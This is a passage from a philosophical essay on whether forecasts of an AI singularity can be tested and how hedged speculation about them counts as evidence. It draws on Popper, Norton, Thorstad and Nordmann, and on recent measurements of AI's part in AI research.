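Kai Nielsen (1963), in *Eschatological Verification*, objected that Hick's religious claim can't even be verified. Hick said that people in the afterlife would know God exists because they would experience the fulfilment of God's purpose for them. But they could recognise that experience only if they already understood what "God" means, which is what Hick was trying to explain. Forecasters of the singularity can make a similar mistake. If they say people will recognise the singularity by how profound it is, and explain "profound" only as the sort of change a singularity brings, then no one could confirm the forecast even if it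 came true. An undated forecast therefore needs a clear description of the event more than a dated one does, because only the event's occurrence can ever settle it.

Popper gave a stranger example in an appendix to *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). Suppose somebody claims that some sequence of Latin couplets will make the Devil appear if recited in the right way at the right time and place. One successful recital would prove this, but no failure could refute it, because there are always other verses to try. Popper believed the claim was false, but he pointed out that on a purely formal reckoning it is almost certain to be true in a large enough universe.

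The word "eventually" gives a singularity forecaster the same advantage, because it commits them to very little. Suppose the chance of a singularity is only 1% in each century, given that none has happened before. Over 500 centuries, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is more than 99%. Someone who thinks a singularity is very unlikely in any period they care about could therefore agree that one will almost certainly happen eventually. The calculation fails if people die out first or if a singularity is impossible.

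### Four wordings compared

Hedges add a separate problem. Suppose four people make forecasts in 2026 about a singularity, and all mean the same clearly described event. The first says it will happen by 2045, the second says there is a 60% chance it will happen by 2045, the third says it will happen eventually, and the fourth says it might happen.

The person who says "will by 2045" takes the biggest risk. If 2045 ends without a singularity, they were wrong.

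No outcome contradicts a forecast of 60%. Popper conceded that probability statements are "in principle impervious to strict falsification", which troubled him because scientists depend on them heavily. Even a thousand heads in a row don't contradict the statement that a coin's chance of heads is one-half. He proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as if the theory ruled them out. He acknowledged that somebody then has to decide how improbable a result must be, and statisticians have never agreed on a single answer.

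A singularity forecast with a 60% probability doesn't come close to any such line, since an outcome with a 40% chance is ordinary. The outcome is still evidence when there is a rival forecast to compare. Suppose a sceptic gives a singularity by 2045 a 20% chance, and the forecaster gives it 60%. If none comes by then, the forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.4 and the sceptic 0.8, so the odds on the forecaster's view against the sceptic's fall by half. If one does come, those odds triple.

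If 2045 passes without a singularity, that doesn't refute a forecast that one "will eventually" happen. It also doesn't refute a forecast that one "might" happen, which claims only that what people knew in 2026 left the possibility open. A singularity would prove both forecasts right, including "might", because nobody can know that something won't happen if it is going to. But the "might" forecast would deserve much less credit, because it would be right even if the forecaster had privately put the chance at one in a thousand.

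| Wording in 2026 | If a singularity comes by the end of 2045 | If none has come by then | Other evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will happen by 2045" | Right | Wrong | Anything that makes a later date, or never, more likely |
| "60% by 2045" | Odds against a 20% forecaster triple | Odds against a 20% forecaster halve | The same |
| "Will happen eventually" | Right | No effect | Anything that makes "never" more likely |
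| "Might happen" | Right, but so was "might not" | No effect | Only something that already ruled it out in 2026 |

Adding a date to a forecast that says "might" hardly helps, because once the year has passed the forecaster can still answer as Alex did about the keys. A date makes a forecast testable only if the forecaster also commits to a level of confidence.

### One forecast or two hundred

Forecasters can hedge and still make testable forecasts. Weather forecasters hedge every day, and their forecasts can be tested because there are many of them and each has a date.

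Readers can check a forecaster's calibration across many forecasts, even though no single failure contradicts a probability. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and only 40 happen, the results count strongly against the forecasts. If the true chances were 60%, 40 or fewer events would happen less than once in ten thousand tries. This applies Popper's rule of treating sufficiently improbable results as refutations, and the exact threshold matters much less with 100 forecasts than with one.

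Pooling a forecaster's predictions can give even the word "might" a measurable meaning. If a forecaster says that each of 200 things might happen within a year, and 30 of them do, readers can take this forecaster's "might" to mean a probability of about 15%, as long as the forecaster uses the word consistently and goes on choosing similar events.

A single dated forecast gives a reader at most one comparison, like the halving or tripling above. That is weak evidence about the forecaster, and the reader would have to wait nineteen years for it. A single undated forecast doesn't provide even that, so the reader has to rely on indirect evidence, where it matters a good deal whether the forecaster hedged.

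If researchers discovered that each improvement in machine intelligence takes ten times as much work as the one before, a singularity would become much less likely, though not provably impossible. Someone who had said flatly that a singularity will happen eventually would have to account for this evidence, while someone who had said "might" could lower their credence from 0.5 to 0.01 without changing the claim. When a claim has no date and there are no other claims to pool it with, evidence that makes the event improbable is the only remaining way to hold the speaker to account, and the hedge removes it.

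### Who has to prove what

When nobody can test a forecast yet, people may ask which side has to prove its case. The computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the linguist Shalom Lappin argued over this with Olle Häggström, a mathematician who had written about the dangers of superintelligence. All three were academics in Gothenburg.

In *AI Dangers*, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) gave several reasons for doubting that a singularity was coming. Kurzweil and others argue from Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, but that is a hardware trend that physical limits will eventually stop. AI itself had improved in irregular spurts. Its recent successes were mostly in narrow tasks such as recognising images, for which people had labelled large amounts of data, and the programs did not improve themselves as Good had imagined. Dubhashi and Lappin also did not think that mapping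 the brain would be enough to reproduce thought. Scientists had essentially mapped every connection in the nervous system of a nematode worm by 2006 and still understood little about how its brain worked.

They concluded that much of the case for existential risk from superintelligence "seems to rest on mere logical possibility". Many other threats are logically possible, so people need a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of the technology before they can respond. They thought climate change and gene editing met this standard but superintelligence did not, and they considered AI's effect on jobs a much more pressing danger.

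Some of this evidence is now out of date, since AI systems help to build their successors. But these were the right kind of reasons to give, because they were claims about the state of a technology, and later events could support or contradict them.

Häggström was responding mainly to what the two had said at a seminar and on Facebook, where by his account they relied much more on the burden of proof. In a blog post, he set out two hypotheses. Under H1, superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not achieve it by 2100 except by extreme luck. Under H2, it is relatively easy, and within reach by 2100 if progress continues unhampered. He reported that all three of them agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle, because intelligence comes from physical processes and evolution is unlikely to have stopped at the best possible brain. If so, they agreed on more than "mere logical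 possibility", because they thought superintelligence was at least physically possible. They disagreed about what engineers could do in a century.

Häggström accused his opponents of treating H1 like "all swans are white", so that everyone should accept it until somebody produces a superintelligent machine. He used the term "vulgopopperianism" for this attitude of using a supposed asymmetry between two hypotheses to put the whole burden of proof on the one you dislike. He then invented an opponent who makes the reverse argument, which he thought exactly as arbitrary. This opponent says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some definite obstacle, such as a mathematical proof that nobody can find the right design without searching through an astronomical number of wrong ones. Until somebody produces the obstacle, the opponent concludes, everyone should accept H2.

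On Facebook, somebody asked Dubhashi whether even a small probability of H2 might deserve attention, given the stakes. He answered sarcastically that he and Lappin also ignored the possibility that a black hole at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that the chance of a disaster at CERN was small, but nobody had done the same for AI. Dubhashi asked whether people have to work out the probability of every crazy scenario before they may call something else more pressing. That is a fair question about priorities, but it doesn't support the article's further claim that the probability of a singularity in the foreseeable future is "exceedingly small". Dubhashi and Lappin made this claim while also saying that a meaningful estimate was difficult to compute and that AI was too immature for credible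 risk assessment. They said that most leading researchers shared their view, though Häggström, in the comments under his post, pointed to surveys he thought showed otherwise.

Häggström's demand for symmetry holds up better on some readings than on others. It is plausible as a rule about argument, because both hypotheses make substantial claims about technology over the same period and neither side can win by default. Without the date, H2 would be an open-ended existence claim and H1 its denial, and the comparison with swans would be much closer.

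Treating the hypotheses symmetrically can't mean giving them equal probability, and Häggström didn't say that it did. Suppose someone gave even odds to superintelligence being within reach by 2050, and also by 2100, because they had no reason to favour either side. They would then have to say there is no chance of it first coming within reach between those dates. A critic may also have good reasons to start with a low credence in H2, for instance if few technologies as ambitious have arrived when enthusiasts expected them. But that is an argument from evidence, and further evidence could change the answer, whereas shifting the burden of proof avoids examining the evidence.

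Evidence from actual machines could also refute the sceptics' hypothesis, H1, earlier than the believers' hypothesis, H2. A superintelligent machine built in 2060 would count heavily against H1, though its defenders could still blame extreme luck. H2 can't fail until the end of 2100, and even then its defenders could say that regulation or a war had hampered progress. This difference in timing is not a reason to believe either side in the meantime.

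### Unscientific, untestable for now, or not worth believing

When critics call a forecast unfalsifiable, they may mean that it isn't science, that nobody can check it yet, or that nobody should believe it. These are separate criticisms, and one can apply to a forecast without the others.

Popper used "not scientific" to describe a claim's logical form and didn't mean it as an insult. He thought metaphysical ideas had been of the greatest importance for cosmology from ancient Greece to Einstein. But he didn't think people had to take every unscientific claim seriously. He was willing to reject the claim about Devil-summoning verses, though on grounds other than observation.

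The philosopher of science John Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, thinks that Popper chose the wrong test and that good science is good because the evidence for it is strong. He points out that flat-earthers' claims are falsifiable, since a nineteenth-century map with the North Pole at the centre of a disc makes the distance between the southern tips of Africa and South America far too large. Dowsers' claims to find underground water are falsifiable too, and a German ministry paid for a test of 500 dowsers in 1986. Atomic theory, by contrast, was true but long unfalsifiable, because its defenders had to say that atoms were too small for anyone to detect.

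Norton also shows that falsifiability is an odd guide to belief, because a claim can be falsifiable when its denial isn't. "There will never be a singularity" is falsifiable, since one singularity would refute it, but "there will be a singularity some day" isn't. If people should believe only falsifiable claims, the sceptic wins this argument before anyone has examined the evidence.

Evidence can also count against a claim that no search could refute. Norton asks whether there might be an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen in the periodic table. Nobody can look everywhere for it, but atomic physics gives overwhelming reason to think that no such element is possible. A discovery about the limits of computing could likewise count against the claim that "a singularity will happen eventually", even though no amount of waiting could refute it.

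Saying that a forecast can't be tested now is a milder criticism than saying it can't be tested at all, and it often applies only for a time. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 can't be tested in 2026, but the part about how much computing a thousand dollars will buy will be easy to check in 2045.

Norton does think unfalsifiability is a useful warning sign, because it can point to either of two real problems. The first is that no evidence can bear on the claim, as with universes that never interact with ours. He suggests that people might keep such ideas as scientific speculations in case they prove useful, without treating them as established or as crank theories. The second is that evidence has already gone against the claim and its supporters have explained it away. For example, when physics offered no way for dowsing to work, one defender proposed that dowsers were clairvoyant.

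The timing of a hedge therefore matters. Vinge published his doubts in 1993 alongside his dates, so he didn't add them after the dates had failed. If his supporters start saying "eventually" in 2031, critics will have good reason to be suspicious.

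## Whether hedged speculation counts as evidence

When someone says that a singularity might happen, both the fact that they said it and any argument they give for it may be evidence. It helps to weigh the two separately, because a careful expert may say "might" in casual conversation without giving an argument, and even a careless speaker can pass on a good one.

### What the remark alone is worth

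By Bayes' rule, the remark supports a singularity only if the speaker is more likely to make it when a singularity is coming than when one isn't. Suppose a listener starts with a credence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, that there will be one this century.

The first speaker is an enthusiast who says "might" about almost any exciting technology, in 95% of the cases where the claim is true and 90% of the cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the listener's credence rises only from 10% to about 10.5%.

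The second speaker says "might" only after searching for obstacles, such as a physical limit on computing, and finding none that looks fatal. They would say it in 60% of cases where the forecast is true and 20% of cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9 and the credence from 10% to 25%.

A future singularity can't influence what anybody says today, so the difference between the two speakers has to come from present facts. If a singularity is coming, no fatal obstacle exists, and an honest search for one will often find nothing. The enthusiast never searches, so obstacles hardly affect what the enthusiast says. These percentages are invented, and nobody has the records needed to calculate real ones. But a listener can still ask what would have stopped the speaker from saying "might", and if nothing would have, the remark provides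 almost no evidence.

A hedge can even count against the claim. Suppose an expert always chooses between "will", "might" and "won't". If a singularity is coming, she says "will" 50% of the time, "might" 45% and "won't" 5%. If it isn't, those figures are 10%, 60% and 30%. Hearing her say "might" lowers a listener's credence in a singularity from 10% to about 8%, because she could have said "will" and didn't.

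### Many speakers, one source

If three people search for obstacles independently and all say "might", the listener can multiply their three likelihood ratios of 3 to get 27, which raises the credence from 10% to 75%. But if the second and third speakers only repeated the first one's article, they add no evidence, and the credence should stay at 25%.

Forecasters who agree are usually only partly independent of each other. Thorstad lists Good, Chalmers, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the defenders of the singularity hypothesis. Chalmers took his central argument from Good, so their agreement counts for less than two independent discoveries would. But he also broke the argument into premises and looked for things that could defeat it, so his support still adds some evidence.

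How speakers are selected matters as much as what they know. Suppose an editor wants an expert who will say that a singularity might happen, and will call up to twenty researchers to find one. Each is as careful as the second speaker above and decides independently. If a singularity is coming, the editor is practically certain to get the quotation. If it isn't, the chance that at least one researcher will supply it is still 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. A reader who sees only the published quotation should therefore raise their probability of a singularity from 10% to about 10.1%, even though the expert was careful and sincere. Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also include people who disagree, and Thorstad takes them to show that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis.

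A hedged speculation adds little evidence once a listener has understood and checked the speaker's whole argument, because counting it as well as the argument would count the same reasons twice. It still has some value when the listener can't check a step and has to trust the speaker's judgement.

### Scenarios with several steps

Speakers often give their argument in the form of a story. A typical one might have five steps:

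1. AI systems learn to do all the work of AI researchers.
2. Companies let them do it.
3. Each generation of systems improves the next by at least as much as the last.
4. No shortage of chips or energy interrupts the process.
5. It all happens fast enough to break with earlier history.

If each of the five steps has a probability of 0.8, given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 0.5 per step, it is about 3%.

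The calculation can favour the sceptic by understating the probability of a singularity. If the first step succeeds, the later ones may become much more likely, because whatever made the first possible helps with the rest. A first step with a probability of 0.5 followed by four at 0.9 each gives about 33% again. There may also be other routes to a singularity, and the total has to include their probabilities.

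People tend to mistakenly find a story more believable as it gets longer. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment with 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second outcome can't be more probable, because it requires the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

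The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, which made the two events together easier to imagine. In the same way, "AI companies automate their own research by 2029, which sets off a singularity by 2040" may seem more plausible than "there will be a singularity by 2040".

If a story describes a way an event could happen that the listener had never considered, the listener should raise their credence in the event, but the story must remain less probable than the event. Asking for counts instead of percentages seems to help people avoid rating the more detailed case as more probable. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a health survey, and 65% of them gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made that mistake.

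### How much a credence rests on

A credence shows which way the evidence points, but not how much evidence there is. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence its "weight" in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

Two people are guessing the colour of the next ball drawn from a bag that could contain ten colours. Anna has seen no draws and gives red 10%. Ben has seen 100 draws, with each ball put back afterwards, and 10 were red, so he also gives red 10%. The next three balls are red. If both update by a standard rule, which adds 1 to the number of reds seen and divides by the number of draws plus 10, Anna's estimate rises to 4 ÷ 13, or 31%, but Ben's rises only to 14 ÷ 113, or 12%.

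Two people can each give a singularity a 10% chance for different reasons. One may have compared many past technologies and studied how fast research returns diminish. The other may have picked 10% because it felt suitably low for something strange. They would answer a survey identically, but the second should expect to change their mind much more when new evidence arrives. Many hedged forecasts are probably guesses like the second person's, and repeating such guesses doesn't make them stronger evidence.

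### When speculation is legitimate

Although a bare "might" is weak evidence, speculating can still be acceptable, according to the philosopher of science Peter Achinstein. In *Scientific Speculation*, Achinstein (2019) describes speculating as introducing assumptions without knowing that there is evidence for them. Samuel Schindler explains in a review of Achinstein's book *Speculation* that a fact is evidence for a hypothesis in Achinstein's preferred sense only if, given that fact, the two are more likely than not to have an explanatory connection. The careful searcher's remark, which raised a credence from 10% to 25%, is evidence under Bayes' rule, but the listener would still be speculating by Achinstein's standard.

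Achinstein considers three general policies on speculation and finds fault with each. Isaac Newton's was not to speculate, but Newton broke it in some of his own best work. Popper's was to speculate boldly and then test. William Peden, who also reviewed *Speculation*, reports Achinstein's objection that this policy sets no deadline for the test, and that atomic theory took many centuries to produce results. The third policy, which Achinstein attributes to the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, is to speculate without restraint. Achinstein objects that speculation can harm research. Peden thinks he dismisses this policy too quickly, since Feyerabend saw inventing rival theories as a way of testing the accepted ones.

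Achinstein himself thinks the right policy depends on what the speculator knows and wants to achieve. Schindler finds this disappointingly vague. He also objects that Achinstein's definition counts ignorance as speculation, so someone who has never learned the evidence for man-made climate change would be speculating about it. Chris Haufe (2019), in another review of *Speculation*, complains that Achinstein stretches the word to cover assumptions that nobody puts forward as true.

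In *What to Do If You Want to Defend a Theory You Cannot Prove*, Achinstein (2010) reconstructs how the physicist James Clerk Maxwell argued in 1875 that gases consist of molecules, which nobody could then observe. Maxwell first gave reasons for believing in molecules that didn't depend on how much the theory would explain. For example, experiments had shown that heat is a form of energy, and a hot object that isn't moving must have its energy of motion in parts too small to see. He then derived known gas laws from the theory, followed by further consequences, including a law for the speeds of molecules that no one could test until the twentieth century. Finally, he listed what the theory got wrong. It predicted that a certain ratio of specific heats would be 1.66 for the simplest molecules and at most 1.33 for vibrating ones, but the measured value was 1.4.

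Achinstein concludes that Maxwell could justifiably believe his basic assumptions without proof, but not the further ones for which he had no independent reasons. Maxwell could say only what would follow if those further assumptions were true. Chalmers's case for a singularity has a similar structure. He has an independent reason to think that human-level AI is possible, since the brain is a physical system. He has much less independent reason to think that each improvement will lead to another at least as large.

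The philosopher Adrian Currie rejects Achinstein's starting point and defines speculation by its purpose, not by the amount of evidence. On his account, a hypothesis is speculative when someone puts it forward to be productive: to open a new line of research, help design an experiment, show that something is possible or connect separate pieces of knowledge. Even a well-supported hypothesis can serve these purposes. Currie describes software that searches papers on Alzheimer's disease for hedges such as "might" and "could be", because a hedged sentence often contains a testable idea.

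On Currie's account, it is unfair to reject an idea for lacking evidence if its author offered it only as something to investigate, but fair to object when the author or a journalist then treats it as a finding. A speculation can also fail at its own purpose by repeating what people already imagine. Currie's example is a museum display of *Tyrannosaurus rex* fighting *Triceratops*, a scene that artists had long loved but for which there was no evidence. The claim that a singularity might happen can be a good reason to investigate it, but belief in a singularity has to rest on what the investigation finds.

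### Thorstad's case for a low credence

Thorstad has made one of the most detailed cases that researchers have so far found too little evidence for a singularity. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

The first of his five reasons is that this is an extraordinary claim, one with a low starting probability, and so needs strong evidence. He asks for "many excellent reasons" and writes that it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible (the physical sense of "might"), that present evidence fails to rule it out (the epistemic sense), or that "a few suggestive considerations" support it. He gives no figures, but under Bayes' rule, someone who starts with a credence of 1% needs a combined likelihood ratio of 99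 to reach even odds, and someone who starts at 0.1% needs 999.

Second, good ideas get harder to find. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put vastly more work into research as its productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.

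Third, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. Fourth, growth runs into physical limits, and the best transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance.

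He also warns about extending curves. A well-known 1960 model fitted world population growth up to then and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad then examines the arguments on the other side. Chalmers supports his claim about ever-larger improvements by observing that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at designing machines than the average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Bostrom's model assumes that progress gets easier as machines get more intelligent. He supports this by supposing that roughly constant effort had doubled computer capacity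 every eighteen months, but the effort had grown enormously.

### The best replies

The strongest reply concerns diminishing returns. A reader commenting on Riley Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thorstad's paper points to work by Erdil and Besiroglu, two of the three people who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They showed that standard models of economic growth can produce ever-faster growth even if ideas keep getting harder to find. This result requires that AI can do most useful work and that people can turn extra output into more AI workers.

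Growth in machine capability can accelerate despite diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the amount of research the machines can do, but the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes three-quarters (1.5 ÷ 2) as long as the one before, and growth accelerates. If the next doubling instead needs three times as much research, each one takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and growth slows.

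Thorstad's own figure for chips looks less discouraging when worked out per doubling. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years while transistor counts doubled every two years, so each doubling took only about 14% more work than the previous one. If machines did all the research, and every doubling of transistors raised their research ability by more than 14%, progress would speed up until something else stopped it.

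His last objection is now the important one. If research ability starts at 1 and each doubling of transistors adds 1, the first doubling of transistors also doubles research ability. But the seventh raises it only from 7 to 8, about 14%, and after that each doubling of transistors takes longer than the last. Whether there is an explosion, and how far it goes, depends on which pattern research ability follows.

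His evidence for the slower pattern is mixed, because "linear" depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 at any level of play, so a steadily rising rating means exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent. Nobody has an agreed scale for research ability, so it is hard for either side to show whether that ability grows in step with computing power or more slowly.

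A defender of the paper in the same discussion replies that it is about intelligence, while the growth models are about the economy. The defender also distinguishes *accelerated* growth, which has moved to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising. An economy that grows by 10% every year is growing fast, but its growth isn't accelerating in this sense. The distinction also matters for recent measurements of AI.

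Other readers question the bottlenecks. One suggests that developers who run short of data can write algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more, so a shortage of one resource needn't stop overall progress. Another asks what evidence, short of an actual intelligence explosion, would ever convince Thorstad. The question is fair, because he describes the kind of support he wants only in general terms. Judging by the calculation above, the relevant evidence would be measurements of how much harder each improvement in AI is than the last and how much each one adds to AI's ability to do research.

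A low credence is also easier to defend for some versions of the hypothesis than for others. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes to the critics that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that self-improving AI systems could still change enough in a short time to matter for safety. Thorstad's arguments are strongest against growth as explosive as that in Bostrom's model. They are weaker against a few years of rapid progress that then levels off, which some people would also call a singularity.

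### Measurements of AI's part in AI research

Thorstad's paper appeared in 2024, when there was little direct evidence about AI systems doing AI research. Companies and outside groups have since begun to measure this, so the speculation has been productive in Currie's sense.

The largest figure comes from the AI company Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to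 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The share of work done by AI doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. The evaluation group METR examined the gain in speed inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

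Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Its report is therefore closer to the careful searcher's "might" than to an argument readers can check. It deserves considerable weight because METR is independent and saw internal data, but METR also says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

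Tests of open-ended research suggest the opposite. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a broader test from November 2026. The group, which studies AI trends, tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

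These findings are compatible, because AI can speed up research a great deal by doing the parts that are easy to check. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a program used in protein prediction more than 15% faster than the best human version, with a strategy that experts called similar to that of the best humans "but executed better". It contrasts this with the training method Muon, which cut the time for a standard training task by 21% and came from original research by people.

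Progress on general measures of AI is similarly uneven. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a combined index of abilities rises almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three of four measures, but those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. A single jump to a faster rate is accelerated growth, but showing the accelerating growth that Thorstad doubts would take several more jumps, each to a higher rate than the last.

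How much this evidence should change a credence in a singularity depends on what believers and sceptics expected. Suppose a believer would have given an 80% chance to AI doubling the pace of a leading company's research by late 2026, and a sceptic would have given 40%, since useful tools speed up many kinds of work. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a credence of 10% to about 18%. The ratio would be much larger if the sceptic had expected machines to contribute almost nothing to their own improvement. The failures on open-ended tasks lower the credence, but only slightly, because few believers expected machines to do all the research by 2026.

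The measurements bear mostly on the early part of Chalmers's argument. They make it more credible that machines will match human researchers, and they show that machines can already help to build better machines. They provide almost no evidence for or against the claim about continued growth. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies here, because a doubling of pace over one period doesn't show what will happen after ten more rounds of improvement. The measurements don't show how close the physical limits are, or whether much more intelligent machines would change history as abruptly as forecast.

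There is already a little evidence about bottlenecks. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the slowest step at Anthropic is now people reviewing code. One would expect this from Thorstad's third reason, but the company could hand the reviewing to machines as well if it came to trust them. Epoch AI's proposed taxonomy of AI research work divides the field into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating those ratings every year would show which tasks are holding back the rest. Testing the claim about growth would also require a record of how much research each successive improvement needed.

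## When a possibility is treated as a reason to act

People often go straight from saying that a singularity might happen to saying what someone should do about it, such as fund safety research, change the law or stop developing AI. They needn't believe it will happen, because a disaster can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. But a careless argument of this kind would justify preparing for anything.

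### "If" and "then"

The best-known criticism of such arguments comes from a debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on the scale of atoms and molecules. Enthusiasts expected it to bring immortality, links between minds and machines, and abundance for everyone. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objected to how both they and their critics discussed these prospects. They would start a sentence with a technology that was merely possible ("if") and end it with a consequence that needed attention now ("then"), by which point they were treating the technology as something on its way. One of Nordmann's examples is about AI: if machines come to act more and more on their own, we need to change our criminal codes to hold them responsible.

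Nordmann's clearest example is life extension. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. But he thinks this gets shortened to the claim that anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality any time soon is complicit in murder. The shortened version drops the condition and turns a question for people who have the treatment into an accusation against people who doubt that it will exist. Nordmann doesn't show anyone making this shortened argument in full, though he quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on ageing, who sees no difference between saving lives with medicine and saving them by defeating ageing.

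A growth curve can lead readers to overlook the "if" in a forecast. In 2002, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and about four years later they could send 40. The draft minutes of a workshop included an estimate that, at a similar rate of progress, the interface might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought that readers used to Moore's law would take "if present trends continue" as a virtual assurance.

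Another way to turn a possibility into a reason to act is to shift the burden of proof. Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI depends on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of inferring even odds from a lack of certainty. The accusation has some basis, since Bostrom also wrote that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is "at least as unwarranted" as assuming the opposite. But people don't need even odds to consider an alternative, and Bostrom's advice now looks sounder than Nordmann's description of the prospect as "incredible".

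Nordmann made three charges against this kind of reasoning. He thought it relied on credulity, because people had to believe in a technology before its ethics could seem urgent. He also thought it wasted ethical concern, which is scarce. While ethicists worried about machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already using brain electrodes to change patients' movements and moods, which he thought deserved more attention. Finally, he thought it was unintelligible to ask whether a radically altered humanity would be better off, because people can't strictly imagine being something other than what they are and so have no standpoint from which to judge. Instead, they pick out single traits and ask for more of each, as if they were improving a product.

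The last charge is somewhat convincing against promises about how good life will be after a singularity, especially from forecasters who define it as the point where prediction fails. Nordmann conceded in a footnote that somebody might welcome a singularity because it would be utterly surprising, like falling in love. The charge is not very convincing against the warning that superintelligent machines might kill everyone, since people can understand that without imagining a new kind of human being.

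He didn't object to every conditional about the future. He contrasted the ones he objected to with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if the climate keeps warming as it has. People who heard that warning asked whether the trends were real and whether anyone could stop them, which are questions about the present and the past. Nobody used it to start a debate about the ethics of living under water. It also didn't assume any scientific breakthrough or new technology.

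A conditional claim about the singularity can pass the same test if it leads people to check its condition. This was hard to do in 2007, but the condition "if AI systems keep taking over AI research" now refers to a trend that companies and outside groups measure. The further claim that each improvement will make the next one easier is still an assumption, because nobody has observed this over many rounds.

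### What Nordmann's critics say

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that whether a scenario is speculative is a distraction. She thought ethicists and scientists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, which depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If an outcome is bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies preparing for it even when it is very unlikely. She also thought that if ethicists considered only current or likely issues, they would leave scientific progress without guidance.

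Timing is also a problem. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, discusses the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can influence a technology most easily early on, when they know least about its effects. Nordmann praised ethicists who waited until a real problem appeared, as it eventually did with the toxicity of nanoparticles. Waiting is reasonable for harms that first appear on a small scale, but it is much riskier if the harm could arrive all at once, as some forecasters expect of a singularity.

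Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, gave speculation a more modest role. He thought people could usefully explore imagined futures if they first made clear how much anyone knows about them. He called this exploratory philosophy and denied that it could ever be applied ethics. Nordmann was similarly happy for philosophers to use improbable scenarios to learn about human nature and values, as long as they didn't take the scenarios "seriously enough to believe them". Urueña argues that Nordmann understood anticipation too narrowly, as preparing on the basis of knowledge about what may come, when people also imagine futures to examine the expectations that already guide research.

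Roache's reply is therefore the more serious challenge, because she would let an unlikely scenario guide what people do as well as what they think about.

### Probability times loss

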